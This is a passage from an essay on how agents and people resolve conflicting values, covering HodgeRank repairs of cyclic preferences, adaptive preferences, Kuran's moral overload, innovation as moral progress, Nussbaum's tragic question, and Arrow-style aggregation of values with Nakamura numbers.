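The strength of each preference can suggest how to repair a conflict. Suppose an agent prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2, and C to A by 1. The simplest repair is to drop the weakest preference, C over A, which leaves the ranking A, then B, then C.

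Another method, HodgeRank, keeps all three comparisons as evidence and looks for the scores that fit them best. It chooses scores a, b and c to minimise

(a − b − 3)² + (b − c − 2)² + (c − a − 1)².

Consistent scores would make the three differences add up to zero around the cycle, because a − b, b − c and c − a cancel out. The agent's strengths add up to 6. The best fit spreads this excess evenly, taking 2 from each link. That leaves A ahead of B by 1, B level with C, and C behind A by 1, so the scores are 1 for A and 0 for both B and C.

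| Comparison | Original strength | After dropping the weakest link | After HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C over A | 1 | −5 | −1 |

Both repairs put A first, so they agree if A is available. If only B and C are left, the agent should take B after the first repair but will be indifferent after the second. Telling the agent to make its preferences consistent therefore doesn't settle which repair it should use. Dropping the weakest preference makes sense if the preference for C over A was a slip. If the agent meant it as seriously as the others, there is a case for letting it count against them. We can't tell which is true from the three numbers alone.

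*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which introduced HodgeRank, also uses it to measure how much of a set of comparisons a ranking can explain. The squares of the original strengths add up to 14, of which the consistent part accounts for 2 and the cyclic part for 12, so the ranking captures only about a seventh of what the agent expressed. The method separates cycles among three options from longer ones that contain no such triangles, such as a ring of four options in which the agent has never compared the opposite pairs. It is quick to compute and can be used when some comparisons are missing. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) applies it to data in which each participant may compare only some of the pairs.

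niplav's study tests HodgeRank against the method of making the fewest changes, treating all preferences as equally strong. On a simple cycle of three, neither gives any guidance. Three different rankings are equally close to the original, and HodgeRank declares a three-way tie. niplav then generated every possible pattern of preferences over up to five options and counted the closest consistent rankings. With three options there were 2.6 on average, and with five there were 9.4. Only about 10 percent of the five-option patterns had a single closest ranking.

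These figures show that making the fewest changes rarely produces a single ranking. They don't show that people are this confused, because many of the patterns have missing comparisons, and an agent with no preferences among five options is equally close to all 120 rankings. niplav suggests that one could treat the tied rankings as voters and combine them, though results such as Arrow's impossibility theorem would then apply.

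Repairing inconsistent preferences can also damage consistent ones. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but inconsistent ones about food in general, and would presumably want to keep the consistent parts. In samples with seven options, these parts survived in about 93 percent of cases on average with the fewest-changes method and 83 percent with HodgeRank. Both methods sometimes destroyed all of them. niplav proves that any method guaranteed to keep each consistent part in at least one of its suggested rankings must sometimes suggest a number of rankings that grows exponentially with the number of options.

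A reader of an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, commented that the choice of repair should depend partly on people's preferences about their own preferences, not on simplicity alone. This is close to Haret and Wallner's solution. Preferences about preferences can conflict too, but a person may well have clearer views about which comparisons matter than about the options themselves.

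Pruning always means giving up something the agent preferred. *A fungibility theorem* describes someone who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. If this person follows any consistent ranking, they will sometimes have to choose the option they like less. An agent that has dropped its preference for C over A will likewise take A when offered only those two, although it used to want C. It loses nothing if it never faces that choice, so how much it loses by pruning depends on its circumstances as well as on the strength of the preference. The benefit also depends on circumstances, because part of it is protection against people who might exploit the cycle.

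### Adapting to what is available

An agent can also revise its values to fit its circumstances, so that it comes to want what it can have. In *The Handbook* (also called the *Enchiridion*), the Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised people not to demand that events happen as they wish, but to "wish them to happen as they do happen". He reasoned that we control our desires and aversions, but not our bodies, property or reputations.

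Descartes, in *Discourse on the Method*, made it a maxim to "change my desires rather than the order of the world". He thought that only our thoughts are completely in our power, and that people naturally want only what they think they could somehow get. If he could train himself to regard whatever he had failed to get as impossible for him, he would stop wanting it and regret lacking it no more than he regretted not owning China or Mexico.

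The maxim leaves more room for changing the world than it seems to, because Descartes applies it only after "we have done our best in things external to us". Kuran's diner could follow it and still ask people at the next table for change. The maxim also suits a single frustrated desire better than a conflict between values. Only the combination of the diner's three values is out of reach, so after accepting this, the diner still has to decide which of them to give up.

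Schulz (2014) compares this kind of adaptation with niche construction in biology, in which organisms alter their environment to suit themselves, as beavers do when they build dams. A person who adapts instead changes their desires to suit their environment. If all that matters is that desires and the world match, it should make no difference which one changes.

The political theorist Jon Elster objects to some changes in preference because of how they happen. His book *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox in the fable has a false belief, since the grapes are ripe. If he had simply stopped wanting them instead, he would have an adaptive preference, one that has changed to fit the available options. As the philosopher Richard Holton explains in a preface to the book, a blind causal process changes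 the fox's desires "behind his back", so he has not exercised any judgement. Holton contrasts him with a Stoic or Buddhist who deliberately cultivates desires that fit the world, which seems perfectly rational.

Elster mainly criticizes the utilitarian view that a society should satisfy people's wants. In the book's title chapter, *Sour grapes* (2016 edition), he points out that on this view the fox loses nothing if others keep the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would never get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Holton presents two further problems. If people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy them wouldn't help anyone choose between policies. It also seems plain that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

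Deliberate adaptation avoids the complaint about blind causes, but people can't always do it. Elster admits that he was once too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own characters. People can't reach some states of mind by aiming at them directly. The novelist Stendhal wanted to be natural but couldn't become so by trying. For most insomniacs, trying to fall asleep makes things worse. Trying not to want something may fail in the same way, because it keeps the thing in mind. Descartes himself thought that following his maxim took long discipline and repeated meditation.

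When adaptation succeeds, it removes the motive to change the world. A fox who has stopped wanting the grapes no longer has a reason to look for something to climb on, and may walk past them if they later come within reach. Someone who adapts completely also has no guilt or other moral residue, which Marcus valued as a motive for preventing the next dilemma.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner nevertheless defends many adaptive preferences as rational and worth pursuing. He counts a preference as adaptive whether people first form it or change it in response to their options. On his account, the good ones are those the person would endorse on reflection. Suppose a pianist whose hand injury rules out a concert career comes to prefer teaching. If she thinks about how this happened and is still glad to have the preference, the injury's part in causing it is no reason to dismiss it. Most people's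 tastes in food and work also depend partly on what was available to them.

This defence depends on what counts as reflection. Brief reflection may be too little, since a person could endorse cyclic or otherwise irrational preferences without noticing anything wrong. Requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. Bruckner acknowledges that the notion of reflection needs more work. He also rejects the objection that someone who sets very low aspirations to avoid frustration is wasting their life, even if they endorse those aspirations. A person raised under oppression is a harder case for his view, because their circumstances may have shaped both the preference and the standards they use to reflect on it.

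Changing the circumstances can provide better evidence in such cases. If the pianist's hand recovers and she carries on teaching, her preference no longer depends on having no alternative. If she goes straight back to performing, that suggests she had been making the best of limited options, though she may have been right to do so at the time.

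## Ways of changing the world so that values stop colliding

If the pianist's hand heals, her options improve without any planning. People can also change their options on purpose. They can add an option that satisfies all their values, remove the options or situations that cause the conflict, or separate the values so that each has its own time, place or role.

### Adding, removing and separating

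Adding an option is the most direct method. A $1 bill would have been enough to end the conflict for Kuran's diner.

Removing options can't work in the same way, because if no option satisfies all the values, none of the remaining ones will either. Without the $50 bill, the diner would have had less to think about but would still have left too small a tip. To prevent the conflict, the agent has to act earlier and avoid the situation. Mary would have had no conflict if she had turned down the second friend, because she would have had no promise to that friend to keep.

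People also remove options to guard against what they will want later. Suppose a man likes drinking with his friends and cares about road safety. He can satisfy both values by taking a taxi home, but he knows that by midnight he may prefer to drive. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) discusses the alcohol interlock, a device that stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. It takes away his option to drive drunk at midnight, but gives him the option, while sober, to rule out drunk driving in advance. If a court orders him to install it, the court gains the new option and he only loses one. The interlock enforces his sober preference whether or not that preference is the better one.

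Separation works because values conflict only when they apply to the same choice. A teacher may want to treat all her pupils alike and also to give her own daughter special attention. She can do the first in class and the second at home, so no single choice has to satisfy both values. If her daughter joins her class, the values conflict again, but the school can separate them by moving the girl to another class.

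Keeping two values in separate settings works only if neither value applies in the other's setting. A salesman who values honesty and also wants to please his customers cannot satisfy both values by being honest at home and lying at work, because honesty matters at work too. If he decides that it doesn't, he has revised the value by narrowing it.

One change can combine these methods. Danaher and Sætra describe someone invited to one friend's birthday party and another's retirement party. The guest may have to choose between them unless a car or good public transport makes it possible to spend part of the time at each. Better transport adds the option of separating the two visits in time.

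### Kuran on moral overload

Kuran calls the general problem moral overload. The philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel set out his definition in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (2012), which PDH Academy's *Florida Engineers Laws and Rules Course 2013 to 2015* (2014) reprints. Kuran calls the feasible options the opportunity set. Those that meet every value's minimum standard form the moral opportunity set, and an agent is overloaded when that set is empty.

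A single value can cause overload. In an example from *What Do We Have to Lose?*, a man called Jaap thinks he ought to attend a protest in the United States but can't afford the flight. No other duty competes with this one.

Kuran describes six ways in which people relieve moral overload. The diner could have used any of them.

| Remedy | What the person does | What the diner could do |
|---|---|---|
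| Compensation | Falls short now and does more than necessary later | Leave a bigger tip at the next restaurant |
| Casuistry | Gets round a value on a technicality | Work out 15 percent on the food alone, leaving out the drinks |
| Rationalization | Explains the conflict away | Decide that the service was poor |
| Escape | Avoids the choice | Bring sandwiches |
| Compartmentalisation | Keeps the values to different parts of life | Use takeaway counters when in a hurry and restaurants at other times |
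| Moral reconstruction | Revises a value | Decide that 10 percent is a decent tip |

Compensation, casuistry and rationalization lower a standard for one occasion but leave the long-term value in place. Compensation lets people live up to their values over a lifetime, even if they sometimes fall short. A diner who tipped about 10 percent on a $13.64 meal could bring the average back to 15 percent by tipping 20 percent on the next meal that cost the same, but the extra money would go to a different waitress.

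Rationalization can affect what people do as well as how they feel. Van den Hoven and colleagues imagine a traveller who values both comfort and the environment, and must choose between a car, which is more comfortable, and a train, which pollutes less. The traveller decides that the train is actually more comfortable because it leaves time to read, and takes it. But if the traveller does enjoy reading on trains, this may not be a rationalization, because the train might have satisfied both values from the start.

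Escape and compartmentalisation keep people out of overloaded choices, but van den Hoven and colleagues warn that these strategies can also be ways of neglecting a responsibility. A doctor who never answers the phone at night has fewer hard decisions to make, but the patients who call are no better off.

Van den Hoven and colleagues are also wary of moral reconstruction. They quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that changing a moral code to avoid dilemmas always makes it less demanding. He thinks the agent's peace of mind is a poor reason to weaken a code whose main purpose is to make people give enough weight to the interests of others. Revision is easier to justify if the value was mistaken or has become outdated.

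A milder kind of reconstruction brings both values under a broader one. In 1987 a United Nations commission defined sustainable development as meeting the needs of the present without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The definition covers both economic development and care for the environment, but a government deciding whether to open a coal mine may find that the two still conflict.

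Institutions can make all these remedies easier. The Christian practice of absolution helps people make up for what they have done wrong. In a welfare state, social workers look after elderly people whose relatives are too busy with other commitments. Kuran counts this as compensation, but it also adds an option, since a woman can keep her job while somebody else takes care of her father. This satisfies all her values if she only wants him to have good care, but not if she thinks she should provide it herself.

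### Innovation as a remedy for dilemmas

Van den Hoven and colleagues point out that none of Kuran's six remedies expands the opportunity set. They call this missing remedy innovation. It can be institutional or technical, but they are mainly interested in what engineers can do.

Their argument starts from Marcus's view that moral residue motivates people to prevent the next dilemma, and that people have a duty to do so. In their formulation, people ought to act so that if they ought to do A and ought to do B, they can do both.

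The next step depends on what "can" means. Doing both things may be logically possible but beyond the tools that people have. If S is an older technology and T a newer one, it may be that

¬M_S(A ∧ B) and M_T(A ∧ B),

where M_S means "it is possible with technology S that". If only T would allow people to do both, the duty to make both possible becomes a duty to look for T.

In one of their examples, a parent feels obliged to go to their new neighbours' house-warming party but also has to look after a baby, and no babysitter is available. In ancient Greece, the parent would have had to choose. With a baby monitor, the parent can fulfil both duties by listening for the baby while at the party.

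This solution depends on the party being close to home. If the party were across town, a monitor with a long enough range would still let the parent hear the baby, but the parent couldn't get home quickly. The monitor also doesn't resolve the conflict for a parent who believes that looking after a baby requires an adult to be in the house at all times. If that parent uses it anyway and gradually comes to think that listening is enough, they have revised their values as well as changed their options.

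The paper also gives a simpler version of Marcus's principle, that people ought to act so that they can do each thing they ought to do. This covers Jaap, who has only one duty and can't afford to fulfil it. Van den Hoven and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, because each follows from the other in standard deontic logic. But deriving Marcus's version from the simpler one requires agglomeration, which Williams rejects. Mary can keep either of her promises. If she has no further duty to keep both, her situation already meets the simpler version, even though she will have to break one. Anyone who agrees with Williams should therefore use Marcus's version, which also covers Jaap if A and B are the same act.

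Van den Hoven and colleagues also propose that moral residue often drives technological progress. Their examples show how this could happen but are weak evidence that it often does. One is precision weapons, which might let an army destroy a target without killing civilians, though they add that someone would have to check this independently. Their main historical example is Germany's advanced environmental technology, which they credit partly to the influence of the Green Party in the 1960s. But the German Greens did not become a national party until 1980, and the paper does not compare Germany with other countries.

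Another example is smart security cameras, which are supposed to provide security while limiting the flow of personal data. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, which van den Hoven co-wrote, makes a similar case about phone apps, calling "health vs privacy" a false dilemma. Because of privacy concerns, Norway, Lithuania and Germany abandoned apps that collected data centrally. Other apps, which relied on updates to Apple's and Google's operating systems, used Bluetooth to warn people that they had been near an infected person. These collected very little data and did not store it centrally, and more people in Europe were willing to use them.

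An option can seem to satisfy all the values because somebody has overlooked one. Bluetooth contact-tracing apps, for example, reconciled privacy with warning people about infection. But tracing apps were also meant to give researchers and health authorities data about the epidemic, and an app that collects little data is less useful for that.

### When a larger set of options is moral progress

Van den Hoven and colleagues argue that innovation can be moral progress because it makes people better able to do what they ought to do. Even if no new option satisfies every value, the best one may come closer than any earlier option did.

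They limit this claim to innovations that improve on every relevant value, a condition that is hard to meet. Farmers in many Western countries now produce more grain per hectare than they used to, but less per unit of energy. An extra option does no harm if people can ignore it, but a new technology often replaces the old one. A farmer who would rather use less energy may be unable to compete with neighbours who use the new methods.

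Engineers also risk solving only the part of a problem that they know how to solve. Better crops can increase the supply of food, but van den Hoven and colleagues acknowledge that world hunger may be mainly a problem of how food, income and land are distributed. In that case, a country could double its harvest and still have people who can't afford to eat.

Technology can also change the values by which people judge it, as contraceptives changed sexual morality. Van den Hoven and colleagues reply that technology rarely changes fundamental values, so people can usually judge an innovation by the values they already have. If this reply is wrong, some apparent solutions work partly by changing people's values.

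"Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload" concludes that engineers have a responsibility to develop technologies that help people meet their obligations. It recommends Value Sensitive Design, in which designers treat values such as privacy, trust and justice as goals from the start. For example, a designer of security cameras would ask who needs to see the footage while the design is still easy to change.

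### Nussbaum's tragic question

Institutions can also create conflicts between values, and people can redesign those institutions. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguishes two questions that a choice may raise. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the "tragic question" is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing.

In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon asks the tragic question, "Which of these is without evils?" Nussbaum quotes him in *Martha Nussbaum: Applying the Lessons of Ancient Greece*, an interview with the journalist Bill Moyers. Moyers wondered whether a taxi driver ever faces such choices.

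One of Nussbaum's own examples is much more ordinary than Agamemnon's. The philosopher John Schwenkler recounts in *A “Tragic Question” of Academic Life* that when she was a young professor at Harvard, the philosophy department held its talks at 5 pm, exactly when the child care centres closed. Each time, parents had to choose between attending the talk and picking up their children. Nussbaum felt there was a second problem, because parents had duties both to their children and to their department, and often neither option looked morally acceptable.

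When department talks clashed with collecting their children, parents could pay for help. Nussbaum recalls in *On Day Care at Harvard*, an excerpt from a 2004 book, that she hired a babysitter to collect her daughter on the day of one talk. This gave her another option, but it didn't help parents who couldn't find or afford a babysitter. Parents also couldn't complain, because mentioning child care might make them seem uncommitted to their work. If the department had held its talks earlier in the day, parents could have attended and still collected their children on time, without anyone deciding that philosophy or children mattered less.

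Nussbaum argues that people who ask the tragic question are more likely to think of changes like this. Noticing that both options are wrong gives them a reason to ask why the talks start at five, whereas someone who asks only the obvious question will choose the better option and face the same choice at the next talk.

Nussbaum's main target is cost-benefit analysis, which compares options by adding up what is good and bad about each. She accepts that it helps to answer the obvious question, but argues that it doesn't help people ask the tragic one. It can even hide the problem by leading them to think that once they have found the best option, there is nothing more to consider. An analyst is free to include "hold the talks earlier" among the options, but has to think of it first. Nussbaum's argument is strongest as a point about what prompts people to look beyond the options they are already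 considering.

She also applies the idea to the basic entitlements that a constitution might guarantee. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, a paper for a 2015 conference, she argues that people who lack something they are entitled to, such as basic health or education, suffer an injustice and not just a large loss. On this view, a government that neglects children's education to save money commits an injustice, and it ought to look for a way to avoid having to neglect their education again.

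The same paper describes how the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu made it easier for poor families to send their children to school. A family that depends on a child's wages may have to choose between education and income. The states introduced flexible school hours, with several sessions a day, and a nutritious midday meal. Flexible hours can let a child attend school and work at different times, while the meal gives parents something in return for lost wages. In 2001 India's Supreme Court began ordering schools throughout the country to serve the meal, with guidelines for calories and protein.

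Nussbaum reports that Kerala and Tamil Nadu enrolled nearly every child in elementary school. They also reduced corruption, so their success doesn't show how much the meals or the flexible hours contributed. But it did show other states that nearly full enrolment was possible, which is evidence that a coherent region existed and that a poor state could reach it. The families' problem remained in part, because flexible hours may let a child attend school and still work, and some people think children should not work at all.

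### New options bring new obligations

Danaher and Sætra point out that new options can also create new obligations. Before the guest had a car, missing one of the two parties was excusable. Now the guest can attend both, may promise to, and will need a better excuse for staying away. Similarly, people with only a landline couldn't be reached when they were out, but people with mobile phones may have to explain why they didn't answer.

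This can happen on a much larger scale. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a person's body alive after the brain had stopped working, which preserved organs for transplant. Doctors then had to decide whether it was acceptable to keep a body alive for this purpose. Most ethicists eventually agreed that it was, preferably with the person's prior consent, and the debate also led to a new definition of death as brain death. Danaher and Sætra describe changes in what people believe about morality and take no position on whether the moral truth changes too.

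If "ought implies can" is true, we should expect some of these new obligations, because gaining the ability to help can bring a duty to help. The new option may satisfy all the agent's old values and still leave a conflict, because the agent now has more demands to satisfy.

But a new obligation does not necessarily create a new conflict. A guest who ought to attend two parties and can attend both has more to do, but both friends are glad of the company. The conflict returns only if obligations grow faster than the ability to meet them, for example if a third friend now expects a visit on the same evening. People have some control over this, since the guest can promise fewer visits than the car makes possible, and someone with a mobile phone can tell colleagues not to expect an answer after six.

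Other innovations create conflicts directly. Van den Hoven and colleagues mention prenatal tests, which can show that an unborn child is likely to have a disease. Parents may then have to choose between preserving life and avoiding suffering, and even refusing the test is a choice that earlier parents didn't have to make. Nuclear power can reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but it leaves waste that people will have to store for thousands of years, which raises a question of fairness to future generations. Engineers are working on new reactors and fuel cycles to address the waste problem. Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that some technologies may fail Marcus's principle because they create dilemmas like these. An engineer who follows the principle therefore has to consider the dilemmas an invention would cause as well as those it would prevent.

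### Whether moral struggle is worth keeping

If moral residue motivates people to improve the world, removing the conflicts that cause it might slow moral progress. The philosopher Lily Frank rejects this worry in *What Do We Have to Lose?* She imagines a "moral Shangri-La", where technology makes it easy to behave well. Shops put sustainable food at eye level, street lighting calms people who might get into a fight, and a drug helps people feel compassion for large numbers of disaster victims. The drug changes people themselves rather than their surroundings.

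Frank suggests four ways in which moral struggle might contribute to progress:

- Guilt can make people reflect. Someone who cancels plans with a friend for no good reason may start to think about what friendship requires.
- Distress can make people act. Nurses who cannot do what they think is right sometimes become whistleblowers.
- People who struggle with a hard problem may come up with new responses to it, as some political movements did when they developed nonviolent resistance.
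- Struggle may prevent complacency, because people who never feel torn may assume that they and their society are already good enough.

Frank first replies that progress is possible only if there is something left to improve. If everyone in Shangri-La already behaved as well as possible, they would lose nothing by being unable to progress. She admits that this is too optimistic, and that people with different moral theories would disagree about what perfection is.

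Her second reply, that people can make moral progress without struggle and that technology may help, is more convincing. A doctor who gets an automatic reminder to greet patients warmly can save attention for harder decisions, such as whether a patient with mild dementia is capable of refusing life-saving treatment. People who consistently do the right thing in one area may also notice similar cases they had overlooked. Frank's example is that acceptance of gay, lesbian and bisexual people in the United States gradually led to more acceptance of transgender people. She adds that people with fewer internal conflicts may be happier and less stressed, though she says the evidence on whether this makes them behave better is inconclusive.

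Struggle can also discourage people. Frank cites research which found that moral distress can make nurses numb to ethical problems or lead them to consider leaving the profession. A hospital that removes the cause of the distress may lose an occasional whistleblower, but it will also have fewer problems to report.

Much of her case depends on her initial assumption that the technologies get morality right. If they don't, people's discomfort may be the first sign of a mistake. Suppose a department moves its talks to a time that suits parents but when evening-shift workers can't attend. If the workers feel torn and say so, the department can look for a better time, but nobody will learn that the time is a problem if the department gives them a drug that stops them minding. This is a reason to be more careful about technologies that dull moral feelings than about changes to the circumstances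 that cause them.

Frank accepts that people might lose something other than progress. Aristotle thought that virtuous people know what they are doing and choose it for its own sake, which may be difficult if they are being kind because of a pleasant smell in the street. Kant thought that an action has moral worth only if the person does it out of duty. Frank replies that technologies could remind people why they are acting or help them form good habits, and that people could choose to live with such technologies out of respect for morality. Her last reply fits the simplest changes best. For example, a diner who puts a few $1 bills in the car in order to tip fairly is already acting on fairness, even if leaving the right tip later takes no effort.

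## Several values as voters inside one agent

A new option can make a choice harder, even if adding it takes no resources and the agent's values stay the same. This can happen when an agent compares options two at a time and prefers whichever does better on most of its values. The values then work like voters, and the agent's preferences, like an electorate's, can form a cycle in which every option loses to another.

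Suppose a woman looking for a flat cares about rent, light and her commute. She has seen three flats, and their ranking is different for each value.

| Value | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Light | B | C | A |
| Commute | C | A | B |

A beats B on rent and commute, B beats C on rent and light, and C beats A on light and commute. If she goes with the majority each time, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so her preferences are cyclic even though each of the three rankings behind them is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this pattern, the "paradox of voting", to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

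### Adding and removing flats

With only A and B on the market, she would easily have chosen A, because it beats B by two values to one. The cycle appears when C comes up for rent, because C beats A but loses to B.

As with the three boxes of Christmas ornaments, ruling out one of the flats would end the cycle but also decide the winner.

| Flat she rules out | Winner | Value on which the winner comes first |
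|---|---|---|
| C | A | rent |
| A | B | light |
| B | C | commute |

Choosing which flat to rule out is therefore already choosing between the values.

The order in which she compares the flats can have the same effect. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988) that if a person drops each option as soon as another beats it, whoever sets the order can determine the winner. If she starts with A and C, she drops A, and B then beats C. If she starts with A and B, she ends up with C, and if she starts with B and C, she ends up with A.

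Adding the right flat works better, as it did with the boxes. If she finds a flat D that is cheaper, brighter and closer to her work than A, B and C, she can take it and ignore the cycle that remains among them.

D can settle the choice even if it only comes second on every value, behind A on rent, B on light and C on commute. It then beats A on light and commute, B on rent and commute, and C on rent and light, so it wins if she follows the majority. A flat that came first on every value would win under almost any rule she might use.

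### Arrow's theorem

Any rule she used instead of majority voting to avoid cycles would be subject to a limit that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. If there are more than two options, no rule for combining several rankings into one can meet all five of his conditions. Arrow was writing about people in a society, but the conditions are easy to restate for values.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works however the values rank the options.
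- Ordering: the rule always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if one option is above another on every value, it is also above it in the overall ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single value whose ranking always prevails, whatever the others are.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of two options depends only on how the values rank those two.

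Majority rule meets all of these conditions except ordering. If the woman instead compared the options by rent and used light and commute only to break ties, she would always get a ranking, but rent would be a dictator in Arrow's sense.

A points system breaks the independence condition. Suppose she is choosing among four other flats, which rank W, X, Y, Z from cheapest to most expensive. On both light and commute, they rank X, W, Y, Z. On each of the three values, she gives a flat four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. X gets 11 points and W gets 10. Then X's landlord raises the rent until X is the most expensive of the four. X drops to 9 points, and W wins.

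W was already cheaper than X, and nothing has changed on light or commute, so the independence condition rules out this reversal. That seems too strict, because a large rent rise is a good reason to reconsider X. But X would also have dropped to last place on rent if the landlords of Y and Z had cut their rents. W would then have overtaken X although neither flat had changed, which is what the condition is meant to prevent. Rankings alone can't distinguish a rent rise for X from rent cuts for Y and Z.

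### May's experiment

The mathematician Kenneth May thought that real people's preferences often form cycles of this kind. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that utility theory cannot represent preferences that depend on many criteria, because the theory requires preferences to be free of cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe his informal experiment, in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners.

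| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The candidates form the same pattern as the three flats. Seventeen students, or 27 percent, gave cyclic answers, and all of them chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, as majority rule predicts. The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

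The 27 percent means little by itself, because students who answered by tossing a coin would have produced a cycle a quarter of the time. But about half of those cycles would have run in the opposite direction. If 17 coin-tossers each produced a cycle, the chance that all the cycles would run in the same direction is about 1 in 65,000.

However, the students may not have been following majority rule. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), criticise studies that count cyclic answers, including May's, because people's preferences may vary from moment to moment without ever being cyclic. In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places each time they meet. She picks the first over the second two thirds of the time, the second over the third two thirds of the time, and the third over the first two thirds of the time.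 She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the place nearest to her.

May's students could have done something similar. Suppose each student answered each question by a single attribute picked at random. The chance of a cycle in the direction May found would be (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the chance of one in the opposite direction would be 1/27. Among 62 students, that is about 18 cycles one way and 2 the other, close to May's 17 and 0. This can't be the whole explanation, because only about 9 students would then have ranked the candidates by intelligence. But the calculation shows that shifts of attention can produce much the same cycles as majority rule.

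Asking the same questions repeatedly can help to separate the two explanations. If a person has a consistent ranking at every moment, and only the ranking varies, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

where P is how often the person makes each choice. The adviser just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who always followed the majority of attributes would score 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to many sets of human and animal choices and found no more violations than chance would explain.

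In their preprint *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He returned to May's subject and had people choose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners. They compared four models that rule out cycles with four that allow them, and reported that all the models without cycles accounted for the choices better. May's pattern is possible for an agent with three values, but the evidence that people often choose this way is weak. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people can also trade attributes off against each other, and are more inclined to do so when they notice that they are in a cycle.

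### When a menu is safe

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule always produces a ranking, with no cycles, if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in one line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the options on each side of it less the further away they are.

Suppose the woman is choosing between the city centre, a suburb and a village, all on the same railway line. The centre is best for her commute and the village is worst, while the reverse is true for rent. Her friends live in the suburb and can reach the centre more easily than the village. The suburb beats the centre on rent and friends, and it beats the village on commute and friends. The centre also beats the village, so there is no cycle. The suburb wins, and it is the favourite of the median value, friendship, whose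 favourite lies between those of the other two values.

Flats A, B and C can't be placed on such a line, because each of them comes last on one value. When three options are on a line, a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle one last, since the middle one is either the favourite or closer to the favourite than the far end is. Single-peaked rankings are most likely when everybody cares about the same feature, such as the price of a public project. One person's values usually concern different features, so they will be single-peaked only if something links those features, as distance along the railway does here.

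Single-peaked rankings can still produce problematic ties when the number of values is even. If the order is C, A, B on one value and B, C, A on another, then A ties with B and B ties with C, even though C beats A on both values. An agent can fix this by adding a permanent tie-breaking ranking, called a "phantom" voter in social choice theory, that has a single peak on the same line.

Amartya Sen found a more general condition, called value restriction. Majority rule with an odd number of voters cannot produce a cycle if, among any three options, there is one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. The three flats violate this condition because each is ranked first, second and last once.

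A small change to one flat would be enough to meet it, without adding or removing any flats. Suppose C's landlord cuts the rent until C is cheaper than B but still more expensive than A. C no longer comes last on any value. A still beats B, but C now beats B on rent and commute and still beats A on light and commute, so the woman takes C.

Value restriction is sufficient but not necessary for consistent majority preferences. *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (2022) gives an example of five voters whose majority preferences are consistent even though they violate value restriction and several similar conditions. The same can happen with the flats. Suppose the woman also cares about storage and quiet, and the flats rank A, B, C on both. Then A beats B and B beats C by four values to one, and A beats C by three to two, so adding the two values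 removes the cycle.

Another way to avoid cycles is to require more than a bare majority. A winning coalition is any group of values large enough to settle a comparison when its members agree. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member common to all of them. As *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) explains, Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that a rule leaves at least one option unbeaten, whatever the rankings, if and only if there are fewer options than this number.

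With three values and majority rule, the winning coalitions include rent and light, rent and commute, and light and commute. Any two of these pairs share a value, but no value belongs to all three, so the Nakamura number is 3. The majority preference can therefore cycle only when the menu has at least three flats.

*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) notes that there is an easy formula for rules that require a fixed quota. If there are n values and any q of them can settle a comparison, with q less than n, the number is

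⌈n / (n − q)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The reason is that each of the smallest winning coalitions leaves out n − q values. For the coalitions to have no member in common, every one of the n values must be missing from at least one of them, which takes at least n / (n − q) coalitions.

Suppose an agent has five values. If three can settle a comparison, the number is ⌈5/2⌉ = 3, so only menus of two options are guaranteed to be free of cycles. If four must agree, the number is ⌈5/1⌉ = 5, and menus of up to four options are safe. A fifth option can create a cycle. Suppose the first value ranks the options A, B, C, D, E, and each later value takes the previous ranking and moves its first option to the end. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, and E beats A, each by four values to one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit warn that even a rule requiring eleven values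 out of twelve can produce a cycle once there are twelve options, as the formula implies.

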